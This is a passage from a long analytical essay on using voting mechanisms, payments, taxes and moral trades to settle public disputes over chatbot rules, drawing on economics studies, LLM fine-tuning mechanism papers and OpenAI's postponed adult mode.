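Tideman and Tullock recognized that the scheme could be harsh. It would let neighbors demolish a house to make way for a park if they would gain more than the homeowner would lose. They expected voters to want constitutional limits, such as a ban on proposals to take a person's property without reasonable compensation. Somebody therefore has to decide what people are entitled to before the bidding starts. Otherwise Grok's users could win the right to undress a woman in a photograph if they valued it more than she valued stopping them.

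The scheme also fails if people coordinate their claims. If A and B both claim $50, the change would still pass if either claim were removed, so neither pays anything. Tideman and Tullock admitted this weakness, though they suspected that most voting methods were worse. Online, one person with two accounts could do the same.

Tideman (1983) tried the process in groups of 10 to 60 people. It took some time but wasn't otherwise difficult. Many participants liked being able to show how much they cared, while others strongly resisted giving up one vote per person. The result differed from majority rule in about a tenth of cases, and those reversals were worth 2.25 percent of the net benefit of deciding efficiently. The taxes came to 3.04 percent of that benefit, so a group that threw the money away would have done slightly worse than by voting. The taxes fall as a percentage of the benefit as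 groups grow.

A different problem in larger groups is that hardly anyone's answer changes the result. Answering honestly is still the best strategy, but people lose almost nothing by answering carelessly. A user with 50 cents at stake has no reason to spend ten minutes working out that amount. A company could instead ask a random sample of a few hundred people, each of whom would be more likely to affect the decision.

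### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl helped develop, is easier to explain. People buy votes for or against a proposal, and the cost is the square of the number of votes:

cost = (votes)²

Under quadratic voting, one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. At a flat price, whoever cared most would keep buying votes and everyone else would have no reason to vote. With squared prices, the third vote adds $5 and the fourth adds $7, so people stop when the next vote costs more than it is worth to them. Someone who cares twice as much buys about twice as many votes, as long as both people think a vote has the same chance of mattering. In *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, Tideman and Plassmann (2016) trace the method back through Clarke's tax to William Vickrey's work on auctions. They argue that all of these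 methods apply the principle that people should bear the costs their actions impose on others.

Suppose A, B and C each buy one vote for every $10 they have at stake in the change, with half votes allowed. A buys 3 votes for $9, B buys 2.5 for $6.25, and C buys 4 against for $16. The change passes by 5.5 votes to 4, so C loses despite paying more than A and B together. If the organizers share out the $31.25 equally, C gets back $10.42 but is still $5.58 worse off than under the Clarke tax.

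One objection to both schemes is that bids reflect wealth. A rich person who slightly dislikes sexual fiction can outbid a poor person who would love to read it. Tideman and Tullock claimed only that their process works well for a given distribution of wealth, which doesn't address the disadvantage to poor bidders.

One reply is to replace dollars with credits that have no other use. If everyone gets 100 credits, a person can cast ten votes on one rule or five votes on each of four rules. This removes the advantage of wealth, but it also leaves no money to pay C. The votes show only how much each person cares about one rule compared with the others on the ballot. A microbiologist whom the model refuses every day gets the same 100 credits as someone who uses it twice a year.

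### People who won't name a price

Economists already ask the public to price things that nobody sells. In a typical survey, they ask how much a household would pay to protect a wetland, or how much it would accept as compensation for losing the wetland. Some people say zero even though they care a great deal, because they think the polluter should pay or that nature shouldn't have a price. Others demand an absurdly large sum or refuse to name one. Researchers call these protest answers. They usually ask people to explain them, and often leave them out of the average.

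Leaving protesters out is reasonable if they object to the survey itself, for example because they don't trust the government to spend the money on the wetland. But in a survey about sexual chatbots, many of them would be the moral objectors the economist is trying to count, and excluding them would make the public look more willing to trade than it is. Recording their answers as zero would treat them as indifferent, while recording an infinite price would let one person's answer outweigh everyone else's.

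A Clarke tax can handle one person with an infinite price. If C claims a loss of $1 million, the change fails, and C owes $55. Now add D, who makes the same claim. The change would still fail if either one were absent, so neither pays. Two people with sincere but infinite prices can therefore block every proposal for free, without coordinating. The organizers could require a deposit to back each claim, but then the wealthy would again have the advantage.

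An economist might reply that the survey should measure what people would pay rather than what they would accept, since nobody can pay an infinite amount. People who call something priceless still spend money on other things. If a woman gives $50 a year to a campaign against pornography and spends $2,000 on holidays, we can infer something about her priorities, but not how wrong she thinks pornography is, because she may believe that another $50 would achieve nothing.

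The philosopher Mark Sagoff thought that pricing diffuse stakes confused beliefs with wants. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he described asking his students about Mineral King, a California valley where Disney had once planned a ski resort. Few expected to hike there if it stayed wild, and most would have liked to visit the resort, but almost all thought building it would be wrong. An economist who looked only at what they would spend on lift tickets would have favored building it. Sagoff thought that asking the students to price their opposition would also have been a mistake, because an opinion about what is right should be defended with reasons, not assigned a price. Similarly, someone might pay for a chatbot's adult mode and still think that nobody should offer it.

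Defenders of bidding can answer that elections also count opinions without checking the reasons for them, which is a fair reply to anyone who would settle these disputes by voting. But citizens generally accept that a ballot records what they think ought to happen, whereas someone whose moral objection loses to a higher bid may reasonably feel that the organizers misunderstood what kind of objection it was.

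### Payment rules for language models

Computer scientists have applied these ideas to training. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, imagine several groups that share one model, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals in a city. Each group tells the provider how many members it has and submits a reward model, a program that scores possible answers by how much the group likes them. The provider then trains the shared model to maximize the groups' total satisfaction, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

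Without charges, a group can usually gain by lying, for example by exaggerating its dislike of its least favorite answers, which pulls the model toward the answers it prefers. Sun and colleagues therefore charge each group for the loss its presence causes the others, which is why A owed $15. They prove that each group then does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report, and that an honest group never ends up worse off than if it had received no model and paid nothing. For common ways of training, any other charge that makes honesty the best policy differs from theirs only by an amount that the group's own report can't affect. If the provider's copy of a reward model contains small errors, a group can gain only a little by lying.

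Calculating the charges takes a lot of computation. To find out how much worse off one group made the others, the provider has to train the model again without that group, so ten groups would require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest using versions saved partway through the main run, or stopping the extra runs early, but both shortcuts weaken some of the guarantees.

They tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta, using two simulated groups and no real people or payments. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humor. In another, the groups cared about different qualities in summaries of Reddit posts. To save computing, the researchers chose the best of a set of ready-made blends instead of training a new model for every report. A group that overstated its size or its difference from the other group got a model that better fit its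 preferences, but its charge rose by more than it gained, so honest reporting gave the best result in every case they show.

This would be hard to extend to the public disputes over refusals and sexual content. Sun and colleagues assume that the groups share the same core values and differ slightly in focus. They also scale the scores so that no answer is worth less than zero to anyone, and they give a group extra weight only for its size. These assumptions rule out protest answers, infinite prices, and C, who is worse off because of what the model does for other people.

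More recent papers relax other assumptions. People may find it hard to state what an outcome is worth to them, so the system in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) estimates each participant's costs from their feedback and bases payments on the estimates. Because the estimates contain errors, the paper proves only that honesty is approximately the best policy. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), workers compare a model's answers over many rounds. The platform keeps adjusting the weight it gives each worker, aiming to give honest workers more influence or pay in the long run.

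*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) identifies a case in which people don't need to be paid to be honest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, people choose between pairs of answers. If they can misreport only which answer they prefer, and not how strongly, the training approaches a form of voting in which lying doesn't help. But people were asked for prices to show how strong their preferences were, and a simple vote ignores this. A and B would beat C by two to one even if C stood to lose $4,000. For other methods without payments, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a trade-off between discouraging lies and producing a good model.

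### Harms to people who don't use the product

Sun and colleagues count only people who receive the model, but economists studying social media have found a way to include those who don't. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram in which college students made choices with real consequences.

The usual way to value a platform is to ask how much someone would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a person who quits alone may be left out socially, so part of that price compensates for a harm the platform itself creates. They therefore also estimated how much students would value quitting if the others quit too. By the usual measure, students benefited from both platforms studied, but once the researchers counted the harm to non-users, both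 platforms left students worse off. Many active users would have preferred that the platforms didn't exist.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a student would have to be paid $50 to quit a platform by herself, because her friends arrange everything there, but would pay $10 for everyone to quit. An economist who asked her only about quitting by herself would record a benefit of $50. But the platform's existence leaves her $10 worse off, even though she uses it every day.

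A student may want a chatbot to write his essays only because his classmates' chatbots write theirs, and he might pay to have every chatbot refuse. Asking people what they would pay for a rule that applies to everyone would reveal this preference, which doesn't show up in subscription counts. He wouldn't need compensation, because the rule would remove the pressure to keep up with his classmates.

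The method is less helpful with sexual content. A student who would pay for his classmates to lose access to an adult mode might fear being left out of relationships, or might think they shouldn't have it, and the amount alone doesn't show which. Researchers could also ask what he would pay to remove it from a university on another continent. If the answer is about the same, he probably isn't protecting himself but has what Dworkin called an external preference.

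### Taxes on adult sites

A legislature can also set a price itself, without a survey. Since September 1, 2025, Alabama has taxed companies that run adult websites 10 percent of their gross receipts. The Cullman Tribune's *The new Sin Tax* (2026) reports that the tax covers sales including subscriptions and performances, and that the state says it applies whenever the buyer is in Alabama. The money goes to mental health services. Ben Robbins, who sponsored the law, said he wanted to offset the damage to children who see explicit material, according to Speakin' Out News' *Alabama Enacts 10% 'Sin Tax' on Porn Websites*.

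Utah set a lower rate of 2 percent, starting October 1, 2026. The Utah Legislature's *Online Age Verification Amendments* (2026) put 90 percent of the revenue into an account for minors' mental health, which can pay for treatment, prevention, education and research. The other 10 percent goes to enforcing age checks and protecting minors online. Deseret News (2026) compared this to how states earmark tobacco taxes.

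These taxes come closer to compensation than a Clarke tax does, because the money can help people whom the product may have harmed. The state doesn't have to identify every child or prove what caused each one's anxiety. But the rates don't appear to be based on any measurement of harm. Utah would collect 40 cents on a $20 subscription and Alabama $2, and the same subscription is unlikely to do five times as much harm in Alabama. Utah taxes only what customers pay for access, so an ad-supported site would owe nothing on its free videos, which are presumably what most children find.

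A general chatbot with an adult mode might escape Utah's tax as well. The law applies to websites where more than a third of the material is harmful to minors, and most people use ChatGPT for other things. It is also unclear how to measure that share on a site that generates each answer on request. A service devoted to sexual role-play would be less likely to escape the tax.

*Taxes*, by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade group, argues that a tax specifically on adult content unconstitutionally restricts speech. Paying the tax also doesn't release a company from liability. Under the same Utah law, a site that fails to check ages must still pay damages to individuals if a minor gets access. The state collects the tax on behalf of the public, but it can't waive everyone's claims in return.

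Moral objectors get no money from these taxes, and some may feel worse about the product once their own government has a share of the sales. Brown (2025) wrote that Alabama seemed unable to decide whether to discourage pornography or profit from it. The two are compatible if the aim is to reduce harm, since a tax can cut consumption and pay for treatment, as it does with cigarettes. A legislator who thinks that selling pornography is wrong in itself has a harder time defending the tax, because it gives the state 10 percent of the sales.

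## How do people respond to money, or to a matching concession, on a moral issue?

Bids and taxes rest on the assumption that offering people money makes them more willing to accept something, or at least no less willing. Researchers have found that on some moral issues it makes them less willing. A concession from the other side may work better than money, though there is less evidence for this.

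### A nuclear waste site in Switzerland

In 1993 the Swiss authorities were considering the mountain village of Wolfenschiessen as a site for low- and mid-level nuclear waste. Interviewers asked 305 residents how they would vote at a town meeting if parliament chose their village, and 50.8 percent said they would accept the site (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee 1997, *The Cost of Price Incentives*).

The interviewers then added that parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum, funded by taxpayers across Switzerland. The sum ranged from about $2,200 to $6,500, depending on the version of the question. Acceptance fell to 24.6 percent.

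Residents who refused the payment didn't seem to be holding out for more. When the interviewers raised the offer, only one person changed their mind. Few residents said they took a large payment as a sign of greater danger.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee thought that the money had weakened people's sense of civic duty. Richard Titmuss had made a similar claim about paid blood donors in 1970. The economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow discussed his claim but assumed that a payment would simply add to whatever altruism people already had. In Wolfenschiessen the payment seems to have replaced some of that altruism, and a villager who would take the waste because somebody has to may not want to take it for $2,200.

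Offering money to find principled objectors can misidentify them. At least a quarter of the villagers accepted the nuclear waste site without payment but did not accept it with one. Someone who saw only their answers to the paid offer would conclude that no sum could get them to accept nuclear waste, when they disliked the payment. A company that offered $20 to everyone who tolerates its adult mode might have the same problem. Some people tolerate it because they think adults should decide for themselves, and they might wonder why the company was paying them.

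Results on unwelcome construction projects vary. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee also questioned 206 people in six other Swiss communities, where acceptance fell from 41 to 27 percent when compensation was offered. In Nevada, Howard Kunreuther and Douglas Easterling (1990) had found that tax rebates of up to $5,000 a year neither raised nor lowered support much for a waste repository at Yucca Mountain. In a large randomized experiment in Germany, personal compensation made people less willing to accept a new power line nearby, while compensation for the community had no effect. Some participants may have taken the personal offer as a warning about the power line.

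Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2022) got a more encouraging result in *Nuclear Waste in My Backyard*. They ran a randomized choice experiment on combining a local referendum with economic incentives for the local population, and concluded that this might solve the problem of finding a site. They also found that the prospect of a repository nearby made people less favorable to nuclear power, which they attributed partly to free-riding, meaning that people want the electricity but want someone else to take the waste. Money is a reasonable response to a self-interested objection like this.

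Willingness to take the waste extends beyond one village. In gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* (2024), majorities across Switzerland and in the affected region said they would accept a deep repository in their own area. The body responsible for storing the waste commissioned the poll, so the results deserve some caution.

Most of these results come from hypothetical questions, but researchers have offered real money for blood donation. In Sweden, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) found that offering about $7 cut the share of women who agreed to become donors from 52 to 30 percent. Letting them give the money to charity brought the share back to 53 percent. The men's behavior didn't change significantly.

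Other evidence on real incentives is mixed. In 2013, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field evidence on 19 rewards for giving blood and found that 18 had increased donations. Chao (2017), in *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, found that offering donors a thank-you gift could reduce giving, and another team replicated the result in 2024. Money can backfire when people think of an act as a duty or a gift, but it often doesn't.

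### Taboo trade-offs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and four colleagues studied what people find offensive about such offers in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). They used the term "taboo trade-off" for a choice between a sacred value, which people think should have no price, and something ordinary such as money.

In one experiment, participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs, such as equipment and better salaries for doctors. Other participants read a version in which two boys needed the only available liver. Tetlock and colleagues called this a tragic trade-off because both options are sacred.

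Participants thought badly of Robert if he kept the money for the hospital. Even if he saved the boy, they thought worse of him when he had spent a long time weighing the boy's life against the budget than when he decided at once. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him for taking his time.

This reaction may explain some of the protest answers economists get when they ask people to put a price on a wetland. If a company asks someone how much money they would take to accept sexual chatbots, the question itself may offend them, and offering a higher sum would then make things worse.

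People who call a value absolute don't always treat it that way. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found that many people held such values less absolutely after thinking of counterexamples. People were also more willing to accept a trade-off when the harm to the value was small or unlikely. A flat refusal in a survey may therefore be an opening position, or a way of saying that the question is insulting.

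People's responses also depend on who pays whom. In *Paying for Kidneys?* (2019), Julio Elías, Lacetera and Macis surveyed 2,666 Americans about paying kidney donors. Many supported or opposed payment regardless of how many extra transplants it would bring, but about a fifth would switch to supporting it if the gain was large enough. Respondents particularly disliked the idea of patients paying donors directly, which they thought unfair.

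A public agency can avoid that by paying the donors and giving the kidneys to the patients who need them most. In *The Morality of Market Exchanges*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2026) conclude from a wider body of evidence that support depends partly on whether institutions can separate compensation from allocation. Separating them does less to address a moral objection to sexual fiction, because the objector minds that the product exists, not how the company decides who gets it.

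### Money for peace

Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and two colleagues tested how people in a violent conflict respond to offers of money. For *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), they surveyed about 600 Israeli settlers, more than 500 Palestinian refugees and about 700 Palestinian students. Each person considered a hypothetical peace deal that required their side to give up something important, such as most of the West Bank and Gaza for settlers, or the right to return to homes in what is now Israel for refugees.

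The researchers offered some people a deal that brought only peace, and others a deal that brought peace and a material benefit, such as $1 billion a year for a hundred years. In the deal offered to the rest, the other side would give up something it held sacred. For example, Palestinians would renounce the right of return, or Israelis would renounce what they believed was their sacred right to the West Bank.

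The results depended on whether people thought that no benefit, however large, could justify the compromise. Nearly half of the settlers thought so. Among people with this view, adding money increased anger and support for violence, while a symbolic sacrifice by the other side reduced both. People who did not treat the issue as sacred did not react to the money this way.

Morteza Dehghani and colleagues found a similar backlash in Iran in 2010. For a small part of the population, nuclear energy had become a sacred value, and both economic rewards and penalties made these people angrier about a deal to give it up. This isn't an independent replication, because Ginges and Atran were part of the team. The Iranian case shows that an issue can become sacred quickly, which matters for chatbots because they are too new for anyone to have inherited a view about them.

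In the Israeli and Palestinian studies, people may have seen money as putting a price on a sacred value, and an opponent's sacrifice as a sign that both sides were giving up something that matters. In Tetlock's terms, the sacrifice turns a taboo trade-off into a tragic one. Another possible explanation is that people simply liked seeing the enemy lose something. In either case, the researchers measured only what people said about hypothetical treaties.

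### Ord's moral trade

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed making such exchanges deliberately. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its main example of a direct conflict, two coworkers each plan to give $1,000 to charity, Rebecca to a group that defends gun rights and Christopher to one that campaigns for gun control. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, and both coworkers like Oxfam, which fights poverty, so they agree to send it the combined $2,000 instead. Neither has changed their mind about guns, but each thinks the deal makes the world better.

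The two campaigns don't have to be equally effective. If Rebecca and Christopher each believe their own side uses money twice as well as the other, Rebecca will see the two political gifts together as having the same net effect as a $500 gift to her side. She should still prefer the deal if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to the gun rights charity. The same reasoning applies to Christopher and the charity on his side.

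Ord calls this a pure moral trade, because both parties see the result as morally better. In a mixed trade, at least one party gains in some other way. For example, a vegetarian might pay her neighbor to give up meat, which reduces animal suffering and earns him money. Most of the offers in the Swiss and Israeli–Palestinian studies were closer to mixed trades, with money on one side and a conviction on the other. Ord suggests that a market for moral trade could use its own currency, usable only for moral services, to ease discomfort about putting a price on sacred values.

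He also describes several ways in which moral trade can go wrong.

- **Broken promises.** Rebecca can show Christopher a receipt from Oxfam, but it is harder to check that someone has given up meat for a year. Repeated dealings help, and so does a deposit that a cheat would lose.
- **Concessions that cost nothing.** Christopher might have been about to give his $1,000 to Oxfam anyway. Ord calls the confidence that he wasn't "counterfactual trust". A contract can't supply it, and it is easiest to have among friends and over short periods.
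- **Perverse incentives.** Someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop.
- **Harm by other people's standards.** A trade that pleases both parties may make the world worse in the eyes of somebody who wasn't asked. Ord thinks this is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part in trades.

Real markets for moral trade have been small and short-lived. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites let voters in closely contested states swap votes with supporters of other candidates in safe states. US law forbids buying votes for cash, but a federal appeals court later held that the First Amendment protects such swaps "when conducted honestly and without money changing hands".

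Before the 2012 election, the tax law professor Eric Zolt set up a site called Repledge to match donations to the two main parties against each other and send the matched money to charity. It closed before anyone could trade. Ord blamed unresolved legal questions, since the Federal Election Commission had split 3–3 on whether the plan was allowed. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc writes in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025) that the commission eventually approved the plan and Zolt ran out of money.

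### Two experiments on American partisans

Pelc wanted to know who might have used a site like Repledge. In his first survey experiment, in 2024, he asked 2,244 Americans to imagine that they had $100 for a political cause. Half considered donating to a Democratic or Republican cause, and the other half to a pro-choice or pro-life organization. In the scenario, someone called Taylor was about to give $100 to the other side, and a friend suggested that the respondent and Taylor both give to a charity they liked instead, such as a children's hospital.

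On party politics, 86.2 percent of people accepted the swap, and on reproductive rights 73 percent did. Pelc also asked everyone, including those who had accepted, to pick their main reason for hesitating. Each column below covers 1,122 people.

| Main reason for hesitating | Party politics | Reproductive rights |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 305 | 256 |
| My side uses donations better | 136 | 155 |
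| People shouldn't make deals over political or moral beliefs | 160 | 189 |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 44 | 140 |
| None of these | 477 | 382 |

Pelc concludes that practical worries were more common than moral ones. The gap was wide on party politics (441 to 204) but much narrower on reproductive rights (411 to 329), where about three times as many people felt they would be betraying their beliefs. The more an issue resembles abortion, the less one should expect distrust between the parties to be the only obstacle.

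Some people first read a short explanation of logrolling, in which members of Congress agree to vote for one another's bills. This made them significantly less willing to accept the swap, though Pelc had expected it to make the swap seem normal. He suggests that the explanation brought out reservations about moral compromise, or that people disapprove of such deals in Congress and carried that disapproval over to the swap.

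The effect was clear among people who leaned toward judging acts by duties and rules. Pelc found no effect among those who leaned toward judging acts by their results, but there were few of them, so the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in the first group.

Pelc designed his second experiment to make the deal less attractive. He ran it from November 1 to 4, 2024, in the last days of the presidential campaign, with 2,139 participants, all Democrats or Republicans. The money would go to public parks, which he expected fewer people to feel strongly about. The other donor, now called Alex, was randomly described as either a moderate or a strongly committed supporter of the opposing party.

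Even so, 83 percent accepted. Acceptance was 88 percent among people with moderate party loyalties and 78 percent among strong partisans. Whether Alex was moderate or strongly committed made almost no difference (82 and 83 percent). Atheists were more willing to trade than others, and believers were less willing the more religion mattered to them.

Pelc also tested whether making a deal improves people's view of their opponents. People who had already heard that Alex accepted the swap were slightly more tolerant of the other party, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the abstract of a later version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, Pelc wrote that trading may itself reduce polarization by fostering tolerance, a stronger claim than the draft's results support. As of January 2026, Pelc did not list a published version among his articles.

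### Why strong convictions matter

The draft also contains a model of the swap. Each person gains from donations to their own party, loses from donations to the other party, and gains a little from money for parks. Let γ be how much the person cares about a dollar of party donations, and α how much they value a dollar for parks. A Democrat's payoff is then

γ × (own party donation − opponent's party donation) + α × (total given to parks).

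If both people give $100 to their parties, the donations cancel out politically and nothing goes to parks, so the Democrat's payoff is zero. If both give to parks instead, the payoff is 200α. The Democrat therefore gains the same amount from the deal however strongly they feel about politics. The strength of that feeling affects the payoff only if somebody cheats. If the Democrat cheats while the other person keeps the deal, the Democrat gains an extra 100(γ − α).

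The table gives the payoffs when a dollar for parks is worth half a point. A dollar of party donations is worth 1 point to the moderate and 3 to the committed partisan.

| What happens | Moderate | Committed partisan |
|---|---|---|
| Both give to their parties | 0 | 0 |
| Both give to parks | 100 | 100 |
| The person cheats and the opponent doesn't | 150 | 350 |
| The opponent cheats and the person doesn't | −50 | −250 |

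A moderate who means to keep the deal should accept it if the opponent is more than 33 percent likely to keep it too, while a committed partisan should accept only if the likelihood is above 71 percent. These thresholds fit the second experiment, in which strong partisans were less willing to trade, and the first, in which distrust was the most common worry.

Pelc instead argues that strong convictions make the trade less attractive, and that a more committed opponent should make it more attractive because the opponent gives up more. But in his own formula, the Democrat's payoff doesn't depend on the opponent's convictions. A $100 donation buys the same attack ads whether it comes from a fanatic or a moderate. If anything, a fanatic is more tempted to cheat. Pelc attributes the lack of difference between the two versions of Alex to two effects canceling out, but under his formula a more committed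 opponent brings no gain that could be canceled.

An escrow service that holds each donation until both have arrived should help strong partisans most, but it wouldn't help those who think the deal betrays their beliefs.

These choices were also hypothetical, and many participants in both experiments may never have donated to a party. Neither experiment offered the option of giving to the charity without a deal, so some of the people who accepted may have preferred a children's hospital to a political campaign, whatever Taylor did. The 86 percent is therefore better evidence that people don't find such a deal repugnant than that they would sign up for one.

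### A package for a chatbot

Suppose an AI company proposed a similar exchange over its model's behavior. The model would refuse fewer political requests, and in return its sexual defaults would become stricter, with explicit fiction available only to adults who proved their age. Whether this counts as a trade depends on who cares about each change. The scores below are invented.

| Person | Fewer political refusals | Stricter sexual defaults | Whole package |
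|---|---|---|---|
| Debate coach | +10 | −2 | +8 |
| Worried parent | −2 | +10 | +8 |
| Critic who wants both | +10 | +10 | +20 |
| Romance novelist | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The debate coach and the parent could make a moral trade, since each gives way on the issue that matters less to them. The critic who wants both changes gives up nothing. In the United States, people who find chatbots too preachy about politics may well also want tighter limits on sexual content. If so, the package would mostly be a victory for one side. Pelc similarly argues that trades depend on people who care intensely about different things, and that polarization makes such people harder to find as more issues line up with party loyalty.

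The novelist loses from the deal but is not a party to it. In Ord's example, Rebecca and Christopher each gave up a donation of their own, whereas the debate coach would give up the novelist's access to explicit fiction, which doesn't belong to the coach. Even in the deal that writers proposed for Sen's two readers, each man bargained only over his own reading.

### Who could offer it, and who could sign?

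The company controls both rules, so it could carry out the package immediately. But it is a broker, not one of the opponents. In the Israeli–Palestinian study, people softened when the other side sacrificed something it held sacred. A company that restricts sexual fiction gives up some revenue, and the objector might well see that as an ordinary business decision.

A trade between two campaign groups would come closer to Ord's model. A free-speech organization could endorse the stricter defaults on sexual content if a child-safety organization endorsed fewer refusals on political topics. Each would visibly concede something to an opponent, but its members might accuse it of betrayal. In Pelc's study, 140 respondents feared that they themselves would be guilty of betrayal over abortion.

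Neither group could sign an agreement on behalf of millions of users, or even other campaigners. A new organization could form soon after and demand the old rules back. The Bartz settlement bound even authors who never replied to the notice, but those authors had legal claims to give up. People who object to what a chatbot writes for strangers have no such claims.

Ord's worries about trust would apply to some parts of the deal more than others. Checking whether the deal was being kept would be easier than checking what someone reads at home, since either group could send the model a few hundred test requests every month. The groups might still argue over what counts as a political refusal. It would be harder to know whether the company had conceded anything. Newer versions of several models already refuse fewer harmless requests, so the company could be getting the debate coach to accept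 the parent's side of the deal in return for a change it was about to make anyway. It might also launch a looser sexual default than it wanted so that it had something to give up.

The company could avoid these negotiations by announcing both changes in one update, but then no one would have agreed to the trade. The child-safety group could welcome the stricter defaults and go on complaining about political answers. Since the company can change each rule separately, bundling them helps only if critics on both sides treat the bundle as a bargain, and announcing the changes together can't make them do that.

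A legislature has a better claim to make an agreement on behalf of millions of people, because those people elected it and its laws bind those who disagree. Its members also already trade votes, as in Ord's example of an independent senator who holds the balance of power and supports several government bills in exchange for the one policy she cares about most. Trading lets legislators take account of how much they care about each issue, which they couldn't do if they voted on each bill separately.

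American legislators would have more trouble with the political half of the chatbot package than with the age rules. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites in 2025, but *Moody* suggests that a law dictating how a private model handles politics would face a serious First Amendment challenge. If a court struck down only the political half, the child-safety side would keep its gain and the free-speech side would get nothing for its concession. Legislators could write the bill so that striking down either part voids the other, which would protect the bargain but put the age rules at risk.

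Legislators' trades can also hurt the people left out of them. In *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973), the political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams showed that a series of trades, each good for those who make it, can leave everyone worse off. Suppose there are three groups of legislators, one that cares most about political answers, one about sexual content and one about refusals of biology questions. Each pair of groups makes a deal that gives both of them 2 points and takes 5 from the third. After three deals, every group has gained 4 points from its own deals and lost 5 from the one it wasn't part of, so each is 1 point worse off. No group can protect itself by refusing to trade, because the other two would still make their deal, and the group that refused would lose 5 points and gain none.

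## What did money settle when it was at stake in a change to a model's rules?

A campaign group can't sell its supporters' objections, but the company that writes a model's rules is easy to pay because it owns the product, can estimate what a change would earn or cost, and can sign a contract. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had money at stake when deciding whether to loosen their rules. OpenAI planned to let adults have erotica and then dropped the plan. Anthropic refused to lift two limits on military use and lost the Pentagon as a customer.

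### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would produce erotica for age-verified adults, citing the company's principle to "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI planned to launch the feature in December 2025, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. In late March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had postponed it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) relays that reporting and describes what went wrong.

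The principle only covers adults, so OpenAI had to know who was an adult. It relied on software that predicts a user's age, which was wrong about 10 percent of the time in internal tests. These errors can deny an adult a story or give a minor access to one, and the overall rate doesn't show how common each error is. If the software mistook one in ten minors for adults, 100,000 out of every million minors would get access.

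OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it harder than expected to get them to write it reliably. When the engineers used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out.

OpenAI's advisers warned that users could form unhealthy emotional attachments, with serious effects on their mental health. One said ChatGPT might become a "sexy suicide coach". Several families were already suing the company over deaths. Some employees doubted that erotica had much to do with OpenAI's mission of building AI that benefits humanity. Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president for product policy, spoke out against the plan. OpenAI later fired her. The company says it did so over an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies,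 and not because of her opposition.

Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation on sexual chats, a product with "relatively small upside". Grok's owner had just faced bans and threats of legal action because Grok undressed real people in images. The Next Web thinks the investors' objection may have been decisive, but outsiders can't tell for sure. OpenAI said it would research the long-term effects of sexual chats before deciding, and it was also dropping other consumer projects, including its video app Sora, to concentrate on business customers.

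In September 2026 the adult mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). By then OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which should add protections when its software classifies a user as under 18. The advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the software with 982 prompts from accounts registered to adults. According to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*, the testers mentioned homework and puberty and sometimes said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its replies but never moved the accounts into the teen version. The software might do better with a real teenager, because the test lasted a week and it also uses signals such as the age of the account. Even so, few parents would trust it to keep teenagers out of an adult mode.

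### Which objections could revenue have answered?

The objections came from different people and were about different things.

| Objection | Who raised it | Kind of objection | Could more revenue have answered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to OpenAI's reputation | Investors | Risk to the company | Yes, if there was enough of it |
| Scenes that are hard to filter out | Engineers | Mainly risk to the company | It could pay for better filters |
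| Failed age checks | OpenAI's own tests | Harm to users, and legal risk | It could pay for better checks, but not undo the harm |
| Emotional dependence | Advisers | Harm to users | No |
| A poor fit with the mission | Some employees | Closest to moral disapproval | Probably not |

Only the investors' objection depended on how much money the launch would make. They thought the gain was too small for the risk, so they might have supported the launch if OpenAI had forecast ten times the revenue. The higher revenue would not have made a 14-year-old who got past the age check any safer.

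If people paid for the adult mode because they had become dependent on it, OpenAI's income and the harm would rise together. OpenAI could spend some of that income on limits or on support for heavy users, but the advisers might have wanted those safeguards however much the feature earned.

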